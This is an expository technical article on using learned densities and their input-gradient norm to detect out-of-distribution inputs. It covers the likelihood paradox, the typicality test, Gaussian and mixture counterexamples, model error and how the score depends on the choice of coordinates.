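# The input-gradient norm of a learned density as an out-of-distribution score, and what happens when inputs are quantised

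## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a learned density

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a model's training data. Inputs that do come from it are called in-distribution. A network trained to classify photographs of animals and vehicles will also label a picture of a house number as one of these, often with high confidence, and the user cannot tell from the answer that the input was unfamiliar. An OOD detector runs beside the network and flags such inputs, so that the system can withhold its decision or pass the case to a person.

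Some detectors use a model that learns a probability density p(x) from many training examples. The density is high where examples are concentrated and low where they are sparse, so the obvious test is to flag a new input if its density is low. This test can fail badly on images, which led researchers to try other quantities computed from the same model. One of them is the norm of the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input, which measures how steeply the log-density changes there. This gradient requires an input that can vary continuously, and stored pixels, categories and text do not strictly meet that condition.

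### The task and how researchers measure success

Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) state the problem formally in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*. The detector receives training examples x₁, …, x_N from an unknown distribution over vectors of D numbers. It must then give every input a detection score that separates inputs resembling the training data from the rest. The problem is unsupervised when the detector sees no class labels during training. Dauncey and colleagues also require OOD inputs to differ from the training data in meaning, because earlier theoretical work showed that no test on a single input can succeed against every alternative distribution. In experiments, a second dataset provides the unfamiliar inputs.

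The standard method, as in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), is to fit a density to the training set and use −log p(x) as the detection score, so that a high value marks an input as unusual. Other authors flip the sign, so that a high value means in-distribution. The choice doesn't affect the method, but readers comparing papers have to check which sign each one uses.

A detector needs a threshold, and every threshold trades false alarms against misses. Most papers avoid choosing one by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the area equals the probability that a random OOD input ranks as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, counting ties as one half.

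Suppose a detector gives three in-distribution photographs the scores 1, 2 and 4 and two OOD images the scores 3 and 5, where higher means more unusual. The AUROC is the fraction of the six possible pairs of one photograph and one OOD image in which the OOD image scores higher. The OOD image with score 5 scores higher than all three photographs, and the one with score 3 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1 (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*).

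An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank the two datasets in the wrong order. In the example, reversing the sign of every score would change the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.17. A detector with an AUROC of 0.05 therefore separates the datasets very well, but in the wrong direction. Without OOD examples, the user cannot know that the score needs reversing, and a reversal that improves detection of one foreign dataset can ruin detection of another.

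### Four kinds of model

An energy-based model is a network that maps each input to a single number, the energy E(x). Low energy means high density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

The normalising constant Z makes the density integrate to one. Nobody can compute it for images, because the integral runs over every possible image. But log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, and log Z does not depend on x, so ∇ₓ log p(x) = −∇ₓE(x). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents this as the key to training such models without knowing Z.

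A normalising flow is an invertible function f that turns an input into a vector z of the same size, which should follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density exactly:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The second term, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x. Many of the experiments use Glow, a flow for images from 2018. Continuous normalising flows replace the stack of layers with a differential equation that maps noise to data and back, and researchers now often train them with flow matching.

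Autoregressive models put the components of an input in a fixed order and predict each from those before it, so p(x) is the product of the conditional probabilities p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). PixelCNN does this for the pixels of an image, and most language models do it for text.

Diffusion models are trained to remove Gaussian noise that has been added to data at many different strengths. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, describe the trained network as an approximation of ∇ₓ log p_t(x), where p_t is the density of the data after noising to step t. The network outputs this gradient, or a quantity from which one can recover it, without computing p_t. Obtaining the density takes further computation, such as integrating a differential equation along the path from data to noise.

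### Higher density for the wrong images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) discredited the density test in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured the density it gave to SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from Google Street View. They reported bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-density divided by the 3,072 colour values in an image, so a lower figure means a higher density. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. The difference is about 3,300 bits per image, so the geometric mean density was roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for the house numbers than for the CIFAR-10 test images.

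The histograms showed that the entire SVHN distribution had shifted, so a few outliers could not explain the average. Glow trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) also gave a higher density to handwritten digits (MNIST), at 1.833 bits per dimension against 2.958 for FashionMNIST. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, which gives only a lower bound on the log-density, showed the same effect. The effect was not symmetric, since a Glow trained on SVHN's house numbers did not give a higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term, which had raised SVHN's density in their Glow model, but the reversal remained when they trained a flow whose volume term was the same for every input.

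Recent models can still assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like their training data. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (*The Signal in the Noise*, 2026) trained a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.105 against SVHN when they ranked images by likelihood. Kim and Yoon (*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, 2026) got 0.026 with a residual flow, another invertible architecture. Dauncey and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a diffusion model, using the likelihood of a single denoising step. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) attributes the weaker performance of such models relative to purpose-built classifiers to this "likelihood paradox". The result for a given pair of datasets does depend on the model. Kim and Yoon's flow, when trained on clothing, correctly tended to assign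 lower likelihood to handwritten digits, with an AUROC of 0.88.

A good part of the explanation lies in how varied the two datasets are. Write P for the in-distribution data, Q for the OOD data and p for the model. Kim and Yoon build on an identity from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem:

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

The left side is positive when the in-distribution data have the higher average log-density, as desired. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits a distribution and is never negative. H is entropy, which is large for varied, detailed data. For a perfect model, KL(P‖p) is zero and KL(Q‖p) raises the left side. But if Q is much simpler than P, the entropy terms can outweigh KL(Q‖p), and the out-of-distribution data then have the higher average log-density even though the model is perfect.

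Kim and Yoon checked this by adding noise to the house numbers alone. The likelihood AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose steadily and came close to 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01, roughly two and a half of the 256 pixel levels. The noise made the images harder to predict without changing their subject. Bomatter and colleagues found the same bias within a mixed test set, where the images with the highest likelihood were simple and had constant backgrounds.

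SVHN is also a slightly awkward benchmark because its official test images come from a simpler distribution than its training images, as *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) showed. On a standard measure of distance between image sets, two random subsets of the training images were 3.3 apart, while a training subset and a test subset were 16.7 apart. Since simple images get high likelihoods, the simpler test split probably exaggerates the reversal somewhat. It cannot be the whole cause, because the reversal also appears in the clothing and digits experiment, which does not use SVHN.

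### The typical set

The model gives house numbers such high density, yet it never produces one when it generates images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) builds on this observation. Density is probability per unit of volume, and in high dimensions the volumes of regions differ so much that the densest region may hold almost no probability.

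A Gaussian in d dimensions with mean μ and standard deviation σ in every direction shows the effect. Its density is greatest at the mean and falls off as exp(−r²/2σ²) with distance r from the mean. But the volume at distance r grows as r^(d−1), and for large d this growth outweighs the fall in density until r reaches about σ√d. Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell at that radius. With d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and σ = 1, the radius is about 55.4 and typical deviations from it are only about 0.7. The density at the centre is e¹⁵³⁶ times the density on the shell, but samples practically never land near the centre. If the mean is a uniform grey image, the model will practically never generate that image, even though it has the highest density.

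The typical set is the region that holds almost all the probability. In information theory, an input x is typical if −log p(x) is close to the entropy, which is the average of −log p(x) under the model. For the Gaussian, these differ by ½ |r²/σ² − d|, which is zero only on the shell.

The typicality test applies this definition to a trained model. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate the entropy by averaging −log p over the training set, call the result Ĥ, and compute

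|−log p(x) − Ĥ|

for a new input, or the same expression with −log p averaged over a batch of inputs. A large value means that the density is suspiciously low or suspiciously high. They set the threshold by resampling held-out in-distribution data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and every batch of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of in-distribution batches. For single images the two 2026 papers give these AUROCs:

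| Trained on | OOD data | Residual flow (Kim and Yoon): likelihood | Residual flow: typicality | Flow matching (Bomatter and colleagues): likelihood | Flow matching: typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.887 | 0.105 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) | 0.635 | 0.363 | 0.496 | 0.421 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.949 | 0.179 | 0.656 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.608 | 0.728 | 0.688 |
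| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.954 |

The typicality test corrects the worst reversals but does little elsewhere. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it is worse than guessing at detecting faces. The faces' log-densities cluster near the CIFAR-10 average, while those of CIFAR-10 images spread widely, so the test flags unusually plain or unusually busy CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar. Nalisnick and colleagues had already found an extreme case in a Glow model trained on faces, where CIFAR images, taken as a set, had log-densities closer to the training average than held-out faces did.

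The test reduces each input to one number, so it cannot distinguish inputs that share that number. In the Gaussian with σ = 1, a point that is √d from the mean in one coordinate and at the mean in all the others lies exactly on the shell. It passes the test, even though it looks unlike any sample the distribution is likely to produce.

Researchers also disagree about whether typicality is the right diagnosis. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, cited by Bomatter and colleagues, blame errors in the fitted model instead. Other fixes compare the likelihood with that of a second, background model, or subtract a measure of image complexity. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) fits densities to the internal representations of pretrained networks rather than to pixels, where the density is less well behaved. Bomatter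 and colleagues run the flow backwards and check whether the resulting vector looks like Gaussian noise, which raises the AUROC to 0.946 for SVHN but only to 0.671 for faces.

### The input gradient

All of the likelihood-based tests ask how high the log-density is at x. The input gradient describes how it changes nearby. It is the vector of partial derivatives

∇ₓ log p(x) = (∂ log p/∂x₁, …, ∂ log p/∂x_D),

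with one entry for each number in the input. For an image, an entry is the rate at which the log-density changes as one colour value of one pixel rises. The vector points in the direction of steepest increase, and its Euclidean length, the gradient norm, measures how steep that increase is. If the norm is 20, a step of length 0.1 in the best direction raises the log-density by about 2, which multiplies the density by about 7.

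The word "score" has three meanings here. Statisticians call the input gradient the score, or the Stein score, as *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood* (2025) does, and "score-based diffusion model" uses the word in this sense. In OOD detection, a score is the number that a detector gives an input. Barkley and colleagues use both senses in one paper, and define the gradient with a minus sign. Dauncey and colleagues use "score" for the parameter gradient, the derivative of the log-density with respect to the model's weights, which has different properties from the input gradient.

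Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed the gradient norm as a detection score:

s(x) = −‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖.

They named this score approximate mass, and a higher value means that the input looks more in-distribution. They expected the density to change rapidly around a point that has high density but lies outside the typical set. Computing s(x) for an energy-based model or a flow takes one backpropagation pass and requires no labels or OOD examples. It doesn't require Z either, but this is only a limited advantage, since an unknown constant also leaves the likelihood ranking unchanged and cancels in the typicality test. The practical gain is greater with diffusion models, because their networks output the gradient of the noised data's log-density directly but don't output the density.

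## What the mathematics says about where the gradient is small

Approximate mass, the negative gradient norm, works as a detection score only if the norm is usually smaller for in-distribution inputs than for OOD inputs. Researchers have given two reasons to expect this, one for inputs with suspiciously high density and one for inputs with low density. Densities simple enough that their gradients can be computed exactly show where each reason holds and fails.

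### Two arguments for a small norm

Grathwohl and colleagues want to detect inputs that have a high density but lie outside the typical set. They reason that the density is high at such an input but very low around it, so the whole neighbourhood holds little probability. The log-density must therefore change quickly near the input, so the gradient norm must be large. An input in the typical set has neighbours of similar density, so its norm should be smaller. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) uses the norm to measure typicality for similar reasons, but notes that the typical-set account has critics.

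This argument has two gaps. First, a point can lie outside the typical set without being surrounded by low density. Near the mean of a high-dimensional Gaussian, the density is high everywhere, and the region holds almost no probability only because its volume is so small. Second, a gradient measures change at a single point, so it is zero at the top of a peak, however narrow the peak is. A sharp drop in density produces a large norm only for inputs on the slope.

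The second argument comes from Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. By the chain rule,

‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖ = ‖∇ₓ p(x)‖ / p(x).

The norm ‖∇ₓ log p‖ = ‖∇ₓp‖/p can be small even where p is small, because the numerator shrinks along with the denominator. If p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, then ∇ₓp = −p ∇ₓE, so p cancels and the norm is ‖∇ₓE‖.

Far from the data, the gradient norm depends on how quickly the log-density falls with distance r. In a Gaussian, the log-density falls with the square of r, so the norm grows in proportion to r. If the density decays exponentially, the log-density falls linearly and the norm stays constant. If the density decays as a power of r, as in Student's t-distribution, the norm eventually shrinks like 1/r, so the most remote inputs have the smallest gradients. The second argument therefore holds only if the density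 has light tails.

It also doesn't explain how the norm could correct the failure that motivated the search for a new test. Glow gives house numbers a higher density than photographs. If a high density meant a small norm, the norm would rank the house numbers as more normal too. Only the first argument gives a reason to expect that the gradient norm can correct this reversal.

### A Gaussian with equal variances

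Take the Gaussian N(0, σ²I) in d dimensions. Its log-density is −‖x‖²/2σ² plus a constant, so

∇ₓ log p(x) = −x / σ² and ‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖ = ‖x‖ / σ².

The norm rises with distance from the mean and the density falls with it. Each determines the other:

‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖ = √(2[log p(0) − log p(x)]) / σ.

Approximate mass therefore ranks all inputs exactly as the likelihood does, so the two have the same AUROC on every pair of datasets. On the typical shell, the gradient norm is about √d/σ, which is 55.4 for d = 3,072 and σ = 1. At the mean, the norm is zero, which gives approximate mass its highest possible value, also zero. The detector therefore ranks the mean as the most normal input, although the mean is the kind of dense but atypical point that approximate mass should catch.

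Even a Gaussian, with no deep network, reproduces the reversal that Nalisnick and colleagues found in Glow. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 and ranked images by its likelihood. The AUROC was 0.02 against SVHN's house numbers and 0.77 against faces. A Gaussian fitted to the faces got 0.03 against the house numbers.

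In an equal-variance Gaussian, atypical points of high density have small gradients, so there is no general rule that such points have large ones. Trained models can behave differently. In normalising flows, Grathwohl and colleagues found that images with higher likelihood tended to have larger gradient norms, the opposite of the Gaussian relationship.

### Directions with little variance

When the variances differ, the norm and the density no longer rank points the same way. For example, a two-dimensional Gaussian centred at zero, with variance 1 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, has log-density −½(x₁² + 100x₂²) plus a constant. The gradient of this log-density is (−x₁, −100x₂).

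| Point | Log-density relative to the mean | Standard deviations from the mean | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0.2) | −2 | 2 | 20 |
| (10, 0) | −50 | 10 | 10 |

The points (2, 0) and (0, 0.2) have the same density and are equally unusual by any ordinary standard, but one norm is ten times the other. Real samples have a root-mean-square norm of √(1 + 100), or about 10. By approximate mass, (2, 0) is therefore more normal than most real samples and (0, 0.2) is less normal. The last row shows a worse case, a point ten standard deviations out along the wide axis. The distribution will never produce such a point in practice, yet nearly a third of real samples have a larger norm.

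*Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (Hyvärinen, 2005) gives the gradient of a Gaussian log-density with mean μ as −M(x − μ), where M is the inverse of the covariance matrix. A deviation of c from the mean along a principal axis with variance λ lowers the log-density by c²/(2λ) and adds c²/λ² to the squared norm of the gradient. A typical deviation has c² ≈ λ, so each axis contributes about equally to the log-density but contributes about 1/λ to the squared norm. In the two-dimensional example, the narrow axis therefore supplies 99% of the average squared norm, and the detector in effect tests only that axis.

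In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the directions with the least variance are those that change one pixel relative to the next. A Gaussian fitted to photographs will therefore have a large gradient at images with unusual fine detail and a small one at smooth images, whatever they depict. House numbers are smoother than CIFAR-10 photographs, so the gradient norm of such a Gaussian should fail to detect them, as the likelihood does. It will probably fail more severely, because it puts more weight on the directions in which smooth images barely vary. The weights also depend on the units of each coordinate, so rescaling the second axis would change every norm in the table except those of points on the first axis.

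### Comparing the norm with its expected value

In both Gaussians, real samples have a characteristic gradient norm. The norm at the centre is far below that value, which makes the centre unusual, so it is wrong to treat the smallest norm as the most normal. An identity from statistics gives the characteristic value.

Write ∂ᵢ for the derivative with respect to the i-th number in the input. Integration by parts, followed by the substitution ∂ᵢp = p ∂ᵢ log p, gives

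∫ p ∂ᵢ² log p dx = −∫ (∂ᵢp)(∂ᵢ log p) dx = −∫ p (∂ᵢ log p)² dx.

Adding this up over all coordinates gives

E‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖² = −E[tr ∇ₓ² log p(x)].

The trace tr ∇ₓ² log p is the sum of the second derivatives of log p along each coordinate. Its negative, called the curvature κ(x) in this section, measures how strongly the log-density curves downward around x. The squared gradient norm and the curvature therefore have the same average over samples from p. Both averages are d/σ² for the equal-variance Gaussian and 101 for the two-dimensional example.

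Hyvärinen used the same integration by parts to introduce score matching, which trains a model by fitting its input gradient to that of the data. His regularity conditions also apply here. The log-density must be twice differentiable, the average squared norm of its gradient must be finite, and p ∇ₓ log p, which equals ∇ₓp, must approach zero as ‖x‖ → ∞ so that integration by parts leaves no boundary term.

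Those conditions can fail in ordinary cases. The exponential density e^(−x) on positive x has a hard edge at zero. The gradient of its log-density is −1 everywhere, so the average squared norm is 1, but the curvature is zero. Kinks can also break the conditions. If a network of linear layers and ReLU units outputs the energy directly, the energy is piecewise linear, so its measured curvature is zero almost everywhere, even where the gradient is large.

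The expectation must also be taken over samples from the same density that supplies the gradient. For a trained model, the identity holds for images the model generates, and for real images only as far as the model fits them.

Nothing in the identity favours a small norm. It suggests comparing the squared norm with the curvature and treating large deviations in either direction as suspicious. Barkley and colleagues do this with the ratio

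T(x) = ‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖² / κ(x),

the basis of their SCOPED detector for diffusion models. For the equal-variance Gaussian, T(x) = ‖x‖²/(dσ²). With d = 3,072, samples have an average T of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.026. The mean has T = 0, which is 39 standard deviations too low, so the comparison catches the point that approximate mass ranks as most normal.

In this case the ratio adds nothing to the typicality test. That test measures ½|d − ‖x‖²/σ²|, which equals (d/2)|T − 1|, so the two rank inputs identically and fail on the same ones. The ratio may still be useful with diffusion models, where the density is harder to obtain.

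The identity constrains only an average, and individual samples can be far from it. In the two-dimensional example, the equally dense points (2, 0) and (0, 0.2) have ratios of 0.04 and 3.96, and the ratio has a standard deviation of 1.4 across samples, around an average of 1. High dimension reduces this spread only if many directions contribute substantially to the norm. In a Gaussian with 3,062 directions of variance 1 and ten of variance 0.0001, those ten supply almost all of the squared norm. The standard deviation of T is then about 0.43, compared with 0.026 when all the variances are equal, so the Gaussian's mean, where T is 0, is only 2.3 standard deviations below the average T.

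No theorem covers natural images. Wang and colleagues knew of only two cases in which log-densities are guaranteed to cluster around their average: log-concave distributions, which have a single peak, and certain stationary sequences. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, accept that T need not equal 1 throughout the typical set of non-Gaussian data. They rely instead on the empirical finding that in-distribution inputs have consistent values, and compare each new input with those.

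### Flat regions and stray modes

Densities with several peaks have a problem that a single Gaussian does not have. Mahmood and colleagues pointed out that their ratio argument fails where the density is low but flat. An OOD input in such a region, or near the top of a small local peak, has a small gradient despite its low density.

One example is the valley between the peaks of an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means at −5 and 5. At the midpoint, the density is about 134,000 times lower than at either peak, but the gradient is exactly zero by symmetry. Approximate mass therefore gives this point the same best possible value as the peaks. Hyvärinen notes that a zero gradient identifies only an extremum, and that the second derivative is needed to tell which kind. The curvature is about 1 at the peaks and −24 in the valley. The ratio T discards this information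 because zero divided by either number is zero, though zero still differs from T's usual value near 1.

Stray peaks, or modes, are harder to detect. Suppose that a density puts almost all its probability in a Gaussian at 0 and one millionth of it in another at 20, both with standard deviation 1. Near 20 the main component contributes practically nothing, so

log p(x) ≈ log(10⁻⁶) + log N(x; 20, 1).

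The first term is a constant, so its derivative is zero. The gradient at 21 is therefore −1, the same as at 1, even though the density is a million times lower. A likelihood test can distinguish the two points because their log-densities differ by 13.8. The gradient norm can't, and neither can curvature, since the second derivatives are also the same.

Researchers who use score matching have long known about this weakness. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes the method as "completely blind" to how a model divides probability between disconnected components. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) credits Wenliang and Kanagawa with demonstrating the effect in one-dimensional Gaussian mixtures in 2020. The average squared difference between the gradients of two mixtures with different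 weights vanished as the components moved apart. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that the problem remains even when training also matches curvature (second derivatives).

*Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) expresses the gradient of a mixture as a weighted average of the components' gradients, where each weight is the probability that a point at x came from that component. These probabilities shift from one component to another only in the gap between them, so that is where the mixture weights affect the gradient. In the example, reducing the stray mode's share from one half to one millionth moves the crossover from 10 to about 10.7. Samples almost never fall there, so the difference in the gradient does not show up in the training data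 or at a test input near 20.

Enough added noise restores the lost information, because it spreads the components until they overlap. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 is added to the example, each component has a variance of 101. At x = 20 the main component then outweighs the stray one by a factor of more than 100,000, and the gradient points back towards zero with a norm of about 0.20. That is twice the root-mean-square norm of the noised distribution, so the input begins to look unusual. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 is too weak, because the stray component still dominates at x = 20 and the norm there stays close to zero.

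Mahmood and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a toy density with its inliers around 10, a sparse region around 30 and a stray mode around 50. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was enough to give points in the sparse region large norms. Points in the stray mode got large norms at 20 but not at 10. But at 20, some outliers closer to the inliers became hard to distinguish from them. No single noise level suited both kinds of outlier, so their detector combines norms from several noise levels.

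### When the learned density is wrong

These calculations all use an exact density, but a detector has only a learned one, which the training data barely constrain in regions without examples. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that errors in those regions, rather than the geometry of the true distribution, cause the likelihood test to fail. They find it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, even in infinitely many samples, though they concede that nobody can test this. If the assumption holds, the true density at a house number is zero and its logarithm has no gradient, so the norm that a detector computes there comes entirely from the model's architecture and training.

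A very small error can make a model assign higher probability to out-of-distribution items than to in-distribution ones. Zhang and colleagues consider a million equally likely in-distribution items and a model that moves one ten-thousandth of the probability to 100 out-of-distribution items. The model then gives each of those 100 items a slightly higher probability than any in-distribution item. Its average negative log-likelihood on in-distribution items rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156, so the error would barely show up in a standard evaluation.

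Approximate mass works best on a continuous version of this error. Suppose the data follow the Gaussian with σ = 1 in d = 3,072 dimensions, and the model adds a separate Gaussian bump, far from the data, that holds a fraction 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the probability. If the bump has standard deviation τ, inputs drawn from it have 10⁻¹⁰⁰ τ^(−3072) times the density of typical data, so their density is higher only if τ is below about 0.93. In that case their gradient norm, which is about √d/τ, is at least 59.7, while the gradient norm of the data averages 55.4 with a standard deviation of 0.7.

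A bump with so little probability must be narrow to reach a high density, and narrow bumps have steep sides. The argument of Grathwohl and colleagues therefore works here, except for inputs very close to the bump's centre. Elsewhere on the bump, the gradient norm catches inputs that the likelihood test would miss. The gradient norm would miss a bump as wide as the data, but the likelihood test would catch it because the bump's density would be so low.

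On this account, the norm detects a mistake in the model, and the typical set has no special role. Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about the typicality test. They point out that more than one small set can hold nearly all the probability. Among long sequences of independent bits, each with a 75% chance of being 1, the most probable sequence is all 1s, but it is outside the typical set, whose members have about 75% 1s. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-1s sequence gives a set of the same size with slightly higher probability. Lying outside the typical set is therefore not enough to make an input out-of-distribution.

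They also prove that any test based on a single number is no better than guessing against some OOD distributions, and one of their examples applies directly to the gradient norm. In this example, every sample from a two-dimensional Gaussian with equal variances moves to a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. The gradient norm depends only on that distance, so it has exactly the same distribution for the original and moved samples, and the AUROC is 0.5.

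A real model's errors need not be narrow bumps, and its gradient can be badly wrong even where its density is accurate. Adding 0.01 sin(10,000 x₁) to a log-density changes its value by at most 0.01 but changes the first entry of the gradient by up to 100, which is more than the typical norm of the entire gradient in the 3,072-dimensional example. A good held-out likelihood therefore does not guarantee that the gradient norm is meaningful.

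To test an energy-based model away from its training data, Wang and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, drew 80,000 samples from it, and trained the energy-based model and a PixelCNN++ on those samples. They could then compare both models' densities with a lower bound on the autoencoder's own density. For OOD inputs they set half of the autoencoder's latent variables to zero, which should give images of unusually high density. Both models assigned these images higher density on average, but in the energy-based model the densities of the OOD images and ordinary samples overlapped far more than under the autoencoder. Wang and colleagues suggest that, with so few samples for so many dimensions, the network's inductive biases shaped the density there more than the data did. The input gradient is the slope of the same energy, so those biases also affect its norm.

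## Changing the coordinates, and gradients with respect to the weights

We can store a photograph as red, green and blue intensities or as hue, saturation and value. The input-gradient norm depends on this choice, even if the model represents the same distribution of photographs in both formats. Some detectors avoid part of this problem by using the gradient with respect to the weights instead.

### How a change of coordinates alters the gradient

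Let t = T(x) be a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, and let J be its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂tᵢ/∂xⱼ. As in a normalising flow, the change-of-variables formula gives

log p(t) = log p(x) − log |det J|.

By the chain rule, a derivative with respect to t equals J⁻ᵀ, the transposed inverse of J, times the derivative with respect to x. Therefore

∇ₜ log p(t) = J⁻ᵀ(∇ₓ log p(x) − ∇ₓ log |det J|).

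*Score Change of Variables* (Robbins, 2024) derives an equivalent formula and uses it to train a diffusion model in one space and sample in another. If T is linear, J is constant and the subtracted term vanishes, leaving J⁻ᵀ∇ₓ log p(x). *Score Augmentation for Diffusion Models* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses this linear case to train on brightened and rotated images. Doubling every pixel value halves the gradient, while a quarter turn only rearranges its entries, so the norm stays the same.

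Multiplying one coordinate of the input by 10 divides its entry in the gradient by 10. The log-density of every input falls by log 10, so the likelihood ranking and the typicality test are unaffected, but the ranking by gradient norm can change. In the Gaussian with variances 1 and 0.01, the equally dense points (2, 0) and (0, 0.2) had gradient norms of 2 and 20. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 makes both norms 2. In general, if the gradients at two inputs lie along different lines, a linear change of coordinates can give either input the larger norm.

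Approximate mass ranks the centre of a Gaussian as the most normal point, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can reverse this ranking. For a two-dimensional Gaussian with σ = 1, the density in polar coordinates is proportional to r exp(−r²/2), and the gradient of the log-density has a radial entry of 1/r − r and an angular entry of zero. Its norm is zero at r = 1 and grows without limit towards the mean. In d dimensions the radial entry is zero at r = √(d−1), almost exactly on the typical shell.

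Another change of coordinates removes the gradient. We can map a one-dimensional variable x to t = F(x), where F is its cumulative distribution function, so t is the fraction of the distribution below x. The derivative of F is the density p, so log |det J| = log p(x) and the two terms in the brackets cancel. The new variable is uniform between 0 and 1, and the gradient of its log density is zero everywhere inside that interval.

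Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, use the same construction in many dimensions. They pass each coordinate through its cumulative distribution given the earlier coordinates, which produces a uniform density on a cube. Every point then has the same likelihood and passes the typicality test perfectly, so neither can identify outliers. The gradient norm can't either, because it is zero throughout the cube. The curvature is also zero, which leaves Barkley and colleagues' ratio of the two undefined.

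Everyday conversions also have large effects. Dauncey and colleagues calculated that converting 20 CIFAR-10 images from red-green-blue to hue-saturation-value would change their log-densities by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image. That spread of 1.58 is larger than the gap of about 1.08 between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers in Nalisnick and colleagues' original experiment.

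### Whether a detector should depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector should give the same verdict after any continuous, invertible change of coordinates. An input is only a record of some underlying object or event, and an invertible change of format keeps all the information in that record. A perfect classifier would give a photograph of a cat the same label whether the file was a bitmap or an encrypted copy, and they propose that anomaly detection should work the same way. They accept that the format can help a model learn from limited data, but expect it to have no influence in the ideal case.

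Likelihood, typicality and the gradient norm all violate this principle, even with a perfect density. Le Lan and Dinh show that stretching one coordinate by the right amount at each point can give the data almost any chosen density, including one that reverses the original ranking. This challenges the view of Zhang and colleagues that model error causes these methods to fail. Le Lan and Dinh also question that view's assumption that the distributions don't overlap, because even slight Gaussian noise would make those of photographs and house numbers do so.

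Requiring the transformed data to follow a familiar distribution does not help. For data with at least two dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh prove that a continuous, invertible map can exchange any two interior points without changing the distribution. They map the data to a uniform distribution, rotate the inside of a ball that contains both points, and then reverse the first map. The rotation is half a turn at the points' distance from the centre and falls to zero at the ball's surface. For a standard Gaussian, this exchange also swaps the two points' gradient norms.

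Suppose a detector uses only the data distribution and obeys the principle. It must give the same detection score to any two points that such a map exchanges. By the theorem, such a map exists for every pair of points, so the detector must give every input the same detection score. To be useful, it needs further information about which inputs resemble one another.

A fixed, meaningful input format can provide that information. A small numerical change to a bitmap usually leaves the subject of the picture intact, while a small change to an encrypted file may destroy the picture. A detector that treats the two formats differently is therefore using a real property of images. However, people rarely choose a format with anomalies in mind, which weakens this reply.

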